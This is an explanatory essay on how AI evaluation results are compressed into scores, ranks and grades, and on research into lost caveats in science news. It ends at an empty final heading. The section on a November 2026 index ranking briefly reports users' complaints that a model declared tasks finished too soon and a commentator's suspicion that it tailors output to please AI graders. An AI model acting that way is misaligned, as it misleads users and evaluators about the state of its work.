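# What is lost when AI model evaluations are reduced to headline verdicts

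## What does an AI evaluation report, and how does it become a headline?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. AI companies evaluate their own models, and government institutes, universities and independent firms test them too. Regulators use the results to help decide where to intervene (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*). An evaluation of a frontier model (one of the most capable available at a given date) usually produces dozens of numbers, each with conditions attached. But readers outside the field mostly see a headline verdict, which is a single score, rank, grade or label that stands in for all the results.

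### One result in full

In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, a 21-page evaluation of a language model from the Beijing company Z.ai. One result was a score of 91.4 ± 2.0 on a test called GPQA Diamond. A reader needs much more information to interpret that score, and the report contains nearly all of it.

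The number applies to one version of one model. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI ran it on its own servers and chose a compressed version, called FP8, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users. CAISI warns that tests run through Z.ai's online service might give different results.

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. PhD-level experts wrote its multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The "Diamond" subset contains only the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

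The scoring rule is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. Other benchmarks in the same table also run from 0 to 100 but count something else. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Its score is the share of 16 kinds of milestone that the model reaches across all the flaws, so partial progress earns credit. In PortBench, the model rewrites a program in another programming language, and the score counts the hidden test cases that the new program passes. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench and 41.7 on PortBench, but because the two scores measure different things, they don't show that the model is twice as good at rewriting software as at hacking.

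Test settings are the prompt, tools, reasoning effort (how much work the model may do before it answers), number of attempts and surrounding software that the evaluator used. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommended settings, with thinking at maximum. For the mathematics benchmarks, it also used a Z.ai prompt that tells the model how to format its answer. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower.

The surrounding software can matter far more than that. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for Astra on the same benchmark, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Its best score was 62.7% with software that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

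Results by subgroup show where a model is strong and weak. CAISI ran nine capability benchmarks in four domains, and GLM-5.2's scores ranged from 21.4 on ExploitBench to 98.6 on a set of high-school math competition problems. CAISI did not split the GPQA Diamond score by subject, so the score doesn't show whether the model is worse at chemistry than at physics.

The ± 2.0 is a standard error, which is how CAISI labels the error bars in its chart of these results. A standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if the evaluator drew a fresh sample of questions. Extending the score by about two standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval, a range made by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. For GLM-5.2, that range is about 87.5 to 95.3. A reader who took "± 2.0" for the 95% interval would think the result twice as precise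 as it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, requires evaluators to state the confidence level of any interval they give. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9 on the same questions, so GLM-5.2's lead of half a point is well within the margin of error.

The last details in a report are its date and who ran the tests. CAISI dated its report July 8, 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI has no product to sell, but it is an American government office judging a Chinese company's work. The choice of tester made little difference on GPQA Diamond, where NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview* lists a score of 91.2. It made more difference on programming, where Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI had built itself.

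Few evaluations come with this much documentation. CAISI wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Ten governments and blocs have since agreed on some practices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define in advance exactly what they are measuring, partly because the definition limits what anyone can claim from the results. But the guidance explicitly excludes the interpretation of results, which is most of what happens to them after the test.

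### From the test to the headline

A result usually goes first into a paper or system card, then into a release announcement or leaderboard, then into a news story, and finally into a policy brief or a decision to buy. At each stage, someone new decides which details to keep.

An AI company publishes a system card with a new model to describe the tests it ran and the safeguards it built. A system card can run to hundreds of pages, and a research paper can carry long appendices, so space is rarely the reason for leaving something out. Peer reviewers ask researchers for their methods, and regulators and outside critics look for methods in system cards, though the company writing the card is also presenting its own product. Even in these documents, some of the detail is in the notes. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.2-FP8*, a shorter document of the same kind, has notes on how the company ran each benchmark.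 For one benchmark, Z.ai used another company's model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, as the judge and set a ten-minute limit for each task.

Evaluators also shorten their own work. CAISI (2026) put a one-page summary of the GLM-5.2 report on its website. The summary leaves out the benchmark scores but includes a judgment that GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable" model of its open-weight kind when it was released, with overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It also includes some findings on safeguards and a chart with 95% confidence intervals. It is careful for a summary, since it keeps the word "probably", gives the release dates of the comparison models and points to the appendices.

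The comparison with GPT-5.2 is still a different sort of claim from a test score, because it comes out of a statistical model. CAISI used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It assigns each AI model a capability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose capability equals a question's difficulty therefore has an even chance of solving it. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, which gave each model a single capability number. It scaled its chart so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GLM-5.2's number combines its near-perfect results in mathematics with its much weaker results in hacking. On the web page, that number becomes the phrase "similar to that of GPT-5.2".

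A release announcement is meant to launch a product and has room for only a few paragraphs and charts. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan wrote that developers have dozens of benchmarks to choose from, and that the easiest way to make a model look good is to feature the ones on which it beats its competitors. Developers have similar freedom in choosing prompts and comparison models. Chan wrote that specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct, but the headline claims built on them often mislead. His examples are now old, but companies still launch models to win customers. In September 2026, the summary of results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%, the higher of ARC Prize's two figures. OpenAI changed several scores in the announcement within a day of posting it, according to Fortune's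 *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026).

A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by their results. Carro and colleagues grant that ranking systems by a single number is "easy and actionable", but add that it is often much more important to understand when and why models fail. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks models on its Intelligence Index, a composite index that weights and adds scores from several benchmarks to produce one number. In its write-up of Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that at maximum effort the model matched the index score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 while producing about a third as much text per task. That difference matters to customers who pay by the word, but the two equal scores don't show it.

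A news story has a headline of perhaps a dozen words and an opening paragraph that many readers never get past. Editors want something new that a general reader can grasp at once, such as a change in rank. The Next Web's *A cheap Chinese AI model is closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) led with GLM-5.2's climb to fourth place on Artificial Analysis's ranking. The story appeared on July 2, six days before CAISI completed its assessment, so a quick verdict can reach the public before a more careful evaluation is finished.

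Officials must decide whether to regulate and purchasers whether to buy, and the briefing they work from may be only a page long. Political statements are shorter still. In 2025 CAISI compared the performance, cost, security and adoption of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with those of American models. In the announcement by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates". Some buyers can get expert help with the full evaluation. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, a platform through which US federal agencies obtain AI systems. A small firm choosing a chatbot has no such help and may well rely on the leaderboard.

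A reader at any of these stages can recover the lost detail only by finding the original report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for more uniform reporting, would therefore have evaluators state where to find the current authoritative version of their report.

### Four forms of verdict

A score is the form of report closest to the test. OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the set has 43 problems and that Epoch's published scores cover only the 41 private ones. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. Fortune gives Astra's unrounded score as 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41. One more mistake would have lowered the score by 2.4 points. The denominator, the number of cases a percentage is calculated from, is only 41 here,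 and a percentage printed alone doesn't show that.

A rank, such as "fourth", also omits the score, so a reader can't tell whether the gap to third place is wide or trivial. The rank depends on which other models are in the table, so a model can fall three places in a month without changing.

A grade or risk level replaces the number with a category defined elsewhere. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The label is the same in both cases. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level, which is a weaker claim than saying the model had reached it. A report that mentions only "Critical" loses that difference.

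The loosest form of verdict is a sentence, such as "AI fails at diagnosis". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) gave this kind of verdict on GLM-5.3, comparing it with "U.S. AI". Such sentences are easy to repeat because they need no number or benchmark. They also make it easy to overgeneralize, by calling the few models tested "AI" and a particular set of tasks "diagnosis" or "hacking".

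### Variance, category mapping and dates

Much of what goes wrong with headline verdicts comes down to the loss of three features of the original result.

Variance is how much a result would change if the questions, prompts, runs or judges were different. NIST's 2026 report AI 800-3 separates two quantities that people often confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the broader class of questions that the test samples. Headlines are nearly always about the broader class, and the confidence interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes the uncertainty from which questions the test's makers happened to pick.

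Category mapping is the rule that assigns tasks to a named ability, or a score to a grade, rating or risk level. CAISI's "mathematics" domain consists of three sets of advanced high-school competition problems, while FrontierMath consists of problems that can take a specialist days, yet a journalist could fairly describe a high score on either as "good at mathematics". CAISI accepted that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at "coding", but noted that it was using the word to cover both software engineering and hacking tasks. Whether a mapping is justified depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

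Dating a result means recording when the evaluator ran the test and which versions of the model and benchmark it used. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, counts model version, evaluation date, reasoning effort and access to tools among the conditions that shape a result. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from May and July come from different tests with nearly the same name. CAISI dated its verdict on GLM-5.2 with the words "when it was released". Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2's release.

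## What does a single number or grade throw away, and when is it enough?

A headline verdict is produced by applying a rule, such as averaging the scores or ranking the models, to the full results of an evaluation. Those results include every score, its margin of error, the test settings and the date. Many different sets of results can produce the same verdict, so a reader who sees only the verdict can't work backwards to the results.

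A model that averages 80 on two tests might have scored 80 on both, or 98 on one and 62 on the other. Real totals also combine uneven scores. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, lists a total of 26.0 for Mistral Large 4 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with category scores of 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general knowledge and reasoning. A model that scored 26 in all four categories would have the same total but twice the science score.

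The same thing happens inside a single benchmark, whose score is already an average. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes an industrial maintenance agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools. Its overall quality score was similar with extended reasoning on or off. But with reasoning on, its clarity score rose from 61% to 92%, its rate of invented content fell from 12% to 5%, and the agent took about a fifth longer. Its scores for retrieving the right data didn't change. The setting would matter a good deal to an engineer who has to read the agent's reports.

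### Why an ideal reader never gains from the shorter version

The statistician David Blackwell, in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), worked out when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every possible decision. In this theory, an experiment is any procedure whose outcome depends on chance and on an unknown state of the world. An AI evaluation is an experiment in this sense, where the unknown state is how well each model would really perform and the outcome is the set of results. A decision-maker sees the outcome, chooses an action and suffers a loss that depends on the action and the true state. Each rule for choosing an action based on the outcome therefore has a list of expected losses, one for each possible state. Experiment α is more informative than experiment β if, whatever actions are available, a decision-maker can achieve with α every such list that they could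 achieve with β.

Blackwell proved that an experiment α is more informative than another experiment β whenever someone who has seen α's outcome could generate β's outcome from it, adding random noise if necessary but knowing nothing more about the true state. In the simplest case, α is the full set of results and β is a verdict such as their average. Anyone who has the full results can calculate the average, so they can make every choice that the average allows. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states in modern terms that every decision-maker who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule can do at least as well with the more informative signal.

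Whether the reader does strictly better depends on the decision. Consider all the results that share one verdict. A reader who has only the verdict must make the same choice for all of them, while a reader who has the detail can choose separately for each. Writing u for the payoff from an action a,

E[ maxₐ E(u | x) ] ≥ E[ maxₐ E(u | f(x)) ].

A verdict is as useful as the full result for choosing what to do only if, for each verdict, the same action is best for every result that could have produced it.

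Blackwell showed that a reader can replace an experiment's full outcome with a list of that outcome's relative probabilities under each possible state of the world, and lose nothing useful for any decision. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. If a model had the same independent chance of solving each of 41 problems, the number it solved would be sufficient for judging that chance, and knowing which ones it solved would add nothing. Real problems differ in subject and difficulty, so knowing which ones it solved usually does add information.

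Conversely, if one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision, then someone could generate the other source's outcome from it. Blackwell proved this for two possible states in 1951, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a more general proof. It follows that in many pairs of summaries, neither is best for every reader. For example, nobody can calculate a model's average over two tests from its score on the first test, or the first score from the average. A buyer who needs only the first kind of task is better off with the first score, and a buyer who needs both equally is better off with the average.

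### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A scores 80 on each of two kinds of task, while model B scores 98 on the first kind and 62 on the second. Both average 80. Half the buyers need only the first kind of task and half need only the second. Buyers who see only the averages choose at random, while those who see both scores pick B for the first kind of task and A for the second.

| What the buyer needs | Model A | Model B | Expected score, choosing by the average | Score, choosing by the detail |
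|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first kind of task | 80 | 98 | 89 | 98 |
| Only the second kind of task | 80 | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Mean over all buyers | 80 | 80 | 80 | 89 |

The detail is worth 9 points to each group. Choosing one model for everybody doesn't help, since either model averages 80 across the buyers. The example also treats every point as equally valuable, which may understate the loss. On the first kind of task, model B fails 2 times in 100 and model A fails 20 times, so a buyer who must check and repair each failure has ten times as much work with model A.

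Equal weights produced the tie. If the first kind of task has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, model A still scores 80, and model B scores

98w + 62(1 − w) = 62 + 36w.

Model B leads when w is above 50% and trails when w is below it. It scores 83.6 when w is 60% and 76.4 when w is 40%. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides the ranking, even though neither model has changed.

The way a composite index rescales its component scores also affects how much each one counts. Artificial Analysis gives 15% of its index to AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects scored with Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. The company converts each rating to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a 100-point rating gap moves the index by 0.75 points. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same gap would move the index twice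 as much, even though the published weight would still be 15%.

### What is proved about combining benchmarks

Some benchmarks avoid the problem of units by combining ranks in place of scores. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat such a system as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting in 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no rank-based method can do all of the following:

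- work for every possible pattern of task rankings;
- put one model above another whenever every task does;
- prevent any single task from dictating the overall order;
- make the order of two models depend only on how the tasks rank those two.

Common ranking methods fail on the last requirement. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models rank in the order 1, 2, 3 on four tasks, 2, 3, 1 on another three, and 3, 1, 2 on the last two. If a model gets a win each time it beats another on a task, models 1 and 2 tie on 10 wins and model 3 has 7. Suppose a fourth model is added that loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but to model 1 on only six. Model 2 then leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16 (the paper misprints 16 as 17, which doesn't affect the order), even though the original three models are still in the same order relative to each other on every task.

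The theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, and it doesn't show how large the problem is in practice. Zhang and Hardt measured the size of the problem on seven score-based and eleven rank-based benchmarks. They defined diversity as how much the order of the models differs between a benchmark's tasks, and sensitivity as how far the overall ranking could move after a change that shouldn't matter. In the rank-based benchmarks, they added weaker models. In the score-based benchmarks, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which on average keeps the models in the same order on that task but shrinks the gaps between their scores. This has the same arithmetic effect as lowering the task's weight.

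More diverse benchmarks were less stable. With sensitivity measured as the share of model pairs that changed order, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 for score-based benchmarks and 0.61 for rank-based ones. This trade-off is an observed pattern, with no proof that it must hold. The figures also describe bad cases rather than typical ones, because the team searched for the most disruptive changes. Still, the pattern makes sense, because when tasks agree, their weights hardly matter and one ranking describes them all. When tasks disagree, the ranking depends on the weights, and a buyer would want to know about the disagreement.

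Agreement between measures can make a single ranking safe. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, set out conditions under which a majority vote among measures gives a coherent and stable ranking. One is near-consensus, where any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models. Another is that the models fit along a line on which each measure has a single favourite spot and likes models less the further they are from it. (That one requires an odd number of measures.)

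They checked the conditions on 22 older language models and 57 school and professional subjects. Majority voting gave a coherent order every time when they combined three measures of accuracy, but in only 81% of cases when they combined one measure of accuracy with speed and answer length. It failed in formal logic, where GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so any ranking of the three contradicts at least one of those majorities.

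*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions behind a composite score: each benchmark measures roughly one thing; benchmark totals are comparable signs of a smaller set of underlying abilities; and, once you account for the ability, a model's answer to one question gives no further information about its answer to another. The paper tests these assumptions on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks.

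The assumptions did badly, and the preferred description had one general ability shared by all six benchmarks, plus a specific ability for each. Under that description, two models with identical scores on every benchmark can still differ, because one has more general ability and the other has more of the specific abilities. Answers also remained linked in ways none of the six statistical structures explained. One common form of training was associated with better instruction-following but worse reasoning through long stories, so the two changes would partly cancel out in an average.

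The same study contains some of the best evidence for using a single number. The general ability was strong and stable, so a model's overall position is informative. After the team adjusted for differences such as who had submitted the model, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Many entries were variants of the same few base models, so the top may have been unusually crowded. On this evidence, an overall score separates strong models from weak ones well but is poor at identifying the best.

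### Second place in November 2026

On November 17, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that Fable 5.2 led only at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, it tied with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62.

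Early users were less impressed. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reported that testers ran into unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks the model declared finished too soon. Mowshowitz, who collects user reactions to new models, found that reactions to this release were mostly negative and wrote that Astra had great trouble working out what the user wanted. OpenAI believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with". Nobody has counted how often these problems occur, and unhappy users may be more likely to post. But the complaints come from several sources, and OpenAI partly accepted them.

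The index has four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Its nine tests measure communication only in part. In AA-Briefcase, AI judges compare the files that two models produce and decide which are better presented, so a clear report earns some credit. But under the test's instructions, the model can't interact with the user during the task, and none of the nine tests, as Artificial Analysis describes them, involves a conversation with a person. A model therefore can't raise its score by asking a sensible question or explaining itself well in a chat. Mowshowitz also thought Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. If that's right, Astra's presentation score could be too high.

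Long tasks get much better coverage. Tests of multi-step work make up 60% of the index, and AA-Briefcase allows up to 500 steps per task. The terminal tests give no credit for work that fails any check, so a model that stops too early loses points. But AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks, starts each task afresh and often supplies standard versions of the earlier work, so a mistake in week one can't spoil the work in week three the way it might in an office.

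Reliability is also hard to see in the total. On several tests, Artificial Analysis runs each task three or five times and averages the results. A model that always solves half the tasks and never the rest scores 50%, as does a model that solves every task half the time. A buyer could plan around the first model's weaknesses much more easily. Artificial Analysis does score a separate data-analysis test on whether the model succeeds in all five attempts, but that test isn't part of the index.

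The ranking and the complaints can therefore both be right. Astra led the index's test of scientific research tasks and came second on physics problems, but it did no better than its predecessor on a separate index of coding agents. At maximum effort, its "hallucination rate", which measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact, was 59%. That rate makes up 5% of the main index, so cutting it to 9% would have added only 2.5 points, but the cut would matter far more than that to a firm using the model to answer factual questions unsupervised.

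The weights also affect which model ranks first. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current generation of the index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Opus led by 4 points on FrontierCode, a programming test, and Astra led by 4 points on the test of scientific research tasks. Moving about 13 percentage points of weight from the programming test to the science test would have erased Opus's overall lead. That is a large shift for a general index, but a laboratory that does little programming might well want it.

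### The case for one number

Blackwell's ideal reader understands every detail without effort and knows exactly how to use it. Real buyers have limited time, and to use the nine scores behind the index they have to learn what each test measures and decide how much it matters. The detail is worth using only if it improves the expected result enough to justify that effort. A hospital choosing a model for thousands of staff should probably spend days on the question, while someone who wants help with a cover letter can pick the top-ranked model and lose very little.

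If the rankings disappeared, most people would rely on a familiar brand, a friend's opinion or the chart in a company's announcement, not the full table. An index has one important advantage over these. An outside firm chooses the tests and publishes the weights, so developers can't leave out the benchmarks on which they did badly, as they can in a press release. Artificial Analysis calls its index "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric", though it is judging its own product and grants that the index won't suit every use.

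A summary can also protect readers from mistakes. Chance errors on separate tests partly cancel in an average, so the average is less noisy than a single test with 66 tasks, like one of those in the index. A busy reader may mistake a small lead on such a test for a real difference and choose the worse model. Evaluators have to compress their results at some point anyway, since even the detailed table summarizes many thousands of answers that almost nobody should read.

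A verdict is enough when the missing detail wouldn't change the decision, or when the likely improvement isn't worth the effort of finding out. This is easiest to see when one model is at least as good as its rivals on everything the buyer needs, because no rival can then come out ahead, however the buyer weights those needs. A big lead on the index doesn't guarantee this. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader overall but had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of tasks in a computer's command line.

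If no model is best at everything, the index is a good guide only for buyers whose mix of work resembles its own. It is mainly in English and text-based, so no choice of weights would make it a good guide for a call centre that works in Hindi. Success on the tests also has to carry over to the buyer's own tasks. Patel and colleagues describe a competition between AI agents whose organizers compared public rankings with rankings on hidden tests. In the planning contest the correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams, so the public ranking was informative but far from exact. In the execution contest it was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the true figure could easily have been moderately positive or negative.

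The demands on a verdict are lower when the choice is easy to reverse, or when the verdict only narrows the options. Gordienko and colleagues similarly recommend that when measures conflict and no model beats all the others, evaluators report the smallest group whose members each beat every model outside it. A firm that wanted an agent for long unattended jobs could reasonably have used the November ranking to pick three or four models, but it would still have had to try them on its own work.

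## What does research on science news show about where caveats disappear?

Health research reaches the public in much the same way as AI evaluations do. Scientists publish a technical paper, their university or the journal issues a press release, and journalists write stories, but many people read only the headlines. Researchers at Cardiff University have compared these versions sentence by sentence, which shows where the caveats disappear.

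### From the paper to the news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each one with the journal article behind it and with the news stories that followed, 668 in all. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

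- advice to readers that was more direct than any in the article;
- causal claims based on correlations, such as "wine causes cancer" when the study found only that people who drink more wine have more cancer;
- claims about people based on research on animals, cells or simulations.

A statement counted as exaggerated only if it went further than the journal article did. Coders rated causal claims on a seven-level scale that includes, from weakest to strongest, "associated with", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases". They took the main claim of a press release or news story from its title and first two sentences.

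At least a third of the press releases exaggerated in each of these ways, and news stories mostly followed them. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. So most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the universities' press releases, which the scientists had usually approved.

Sumner and colleagues also give these results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 81% corresponds to odds of about 4.3 and 18% to odds of about 0.22. Their ratio is about 20. The odds ratio was 6.5 for advice and 56 for claims about people. These figures are easy to misread, because an odds ratio of 20 here means that exaggeration was four and a half times as common, not 20 times.

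Two later studies used nearly the same method. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 press releases from journals including *The Lancet*, *Nature* and *Science*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined 348 releases from 2014 and 2015, issued by the same 20 universities as in the original study.

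| Source and year of press releases | Kind of claim | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Universities, 2011 | Causal | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Universities, 2011 | Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
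| Journals, 2011 | Causal | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Causal | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Animals to people | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The result is very consistent for causal claims but not for advice, where the link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news disappeared in the replication. Bratton and colleagues think this was because of how exaggerated advice was defined. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press officer added a warning not to eat too much of it, the coders had to count the warning as exaggeration.

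The share of relevant university press releases that made exaggerated claims about people fell from 36% to 21%. Between the two measurements, most of the universities had signed an agreement to be more open about animal research, which committed them to mentioning the animals in their press releases. Bratton and colleagues think the agreement probably caused the drop.

Journalists could restore missing caveats by calling a scientist who wasn't involved in the study, but they rarely do. Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019), in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, found a new quote from an outside expert in only about 7% of British and Dutch stories. Stories without one had 2.6 times the odds of exaggerating a causal claim. The experts may have corrected the reporters, or reporters with time to call an expert may have been more careful anyway.

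### Exaggeration within the paper

These studies use the journal article as their baseline, so they miss any overstatement in the article itself. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) looked at 168 papers with only correlational evidence and estimated that 40% already made causal claims.

Caution also varies from one part of a paper to another. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly each section of articles from eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, the model rated the discussion section as more cautious than both the abstract and the conclusion. The two exceptions covered the humanities and the social sciences. Thelwall used one model and one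 publisher and didn't check the ratings against human judgment. If the pattern is right, anyone who reads only the abstract gets an overconfident account of the main result.

Abstracts in AI research have become less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026), a study of machine-learning papers, found that words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words of abstract after language models came into use. Researchers may be letting the models they write with remove hedges, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

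### Do caveats cost coverage?

The Cardiff studies found little evidence that journalists prefer bolder stories, although press officers expect them to and so have an obvious reason to leave caveats out. In the 2011 university sample, 57% of releases with an exaggerated causal claim got at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

For the 2016 study, Sumner and colleagues pooled the university and journal releases to look at caveats. Only 14% of the relevant releases included a caveat about a causal claim, such as a sentence saying that healthier people might simply have higher vitamin D levels. Of the releases with such a caveat, 63% got news coverage, compared with 47% of those without one. For caveats about advice, 48% of releases with one got coverage and 56% of those without, which is again compatible with no difference.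 Caveats about causal claims appeared in 46% of news stories when the press release had one and in 10% when it didn't. So journalists don't routinely ignore caveats, but when the release had one, more than half of the stories left it out.

All of this evidence is observational, meaning that the researchers recorded what press offices chose to write and didn't change it. Press officers may have included caveats only when the finding was strong enough to attract reporters anyway, which would hide any loss of coverage that caveats cause. A press officer and a journalist may also independently exaggerate a striking paper in the same way. And if caveats became common, journalists might start to ignore them.

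Other evidence is mixed. Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study of 129 press releases in which the exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, though the confidence interval (1.02 to 2.04) only just excluded no effect. They also cite an experiment in which trainee journalists judged press releases that differed only in how strong the claim was and whether there was a caveat. Neither noticeably affected which stories the trainees picked. The trainees most often said they chose stories for the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

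The best way to test whether press releases affect news stories is to change the releases at random. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, did this with 312 releases that nine British press offices were about to issue. For one group, the team suggested wording that matched the headline and main claim to the evidence, with "may" for correlations and direct causal language for experiments. For a second group, it suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got only an irrelevant word change. The press offices could refuse the changes. The team then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each came from.

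News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the team had suggested new wording and 52% when it hadn't. Nearly all of that small gain came from the group given both new wording and a caveat sentence, where 62% matched. The other three groups were between 49% and 52%. The small differences in the stories' main claims and caveats could be due to chance. News coverage was 55% with or without the suggested wording, and 53% with the suggested caveat sentence versus 56% without it. Caveats could therefore reduce coverage modestly, but a large reduction is unlikely.

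The trial had trouble detecting effects because many of the press offices were already writing cautiously. Even without a suggestion, 70% of headlines on releases about observational studies were suitably cautious, compared with 76% with one. This fits a wider change that Bratton and colleagues reported in 2020. Causal overstatement fell from 28% of university and *BMJ* press releases in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, just after the first Cardiff paper attracted wide attention. But the rate in 2011 was about 19%, so the 2014 rate may have been unusually high.

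Adams and colleagues also compared the releases by their final content, regardless of the group to which they had been randomly assigned. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the press release's headline did, and 32% when it didn't. An explicit statement about cause and effect appeared in under 1% of stories when the release lacked one and in 20% when the release had one, so four out of five stories dropped the release's statement. Because this comparison isn't randomized, it has the same weakness as the earlier studies. But the statements that did appear very likely came from the releases, since journalists almost never added one themselves.

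### The headline and the people who stop there

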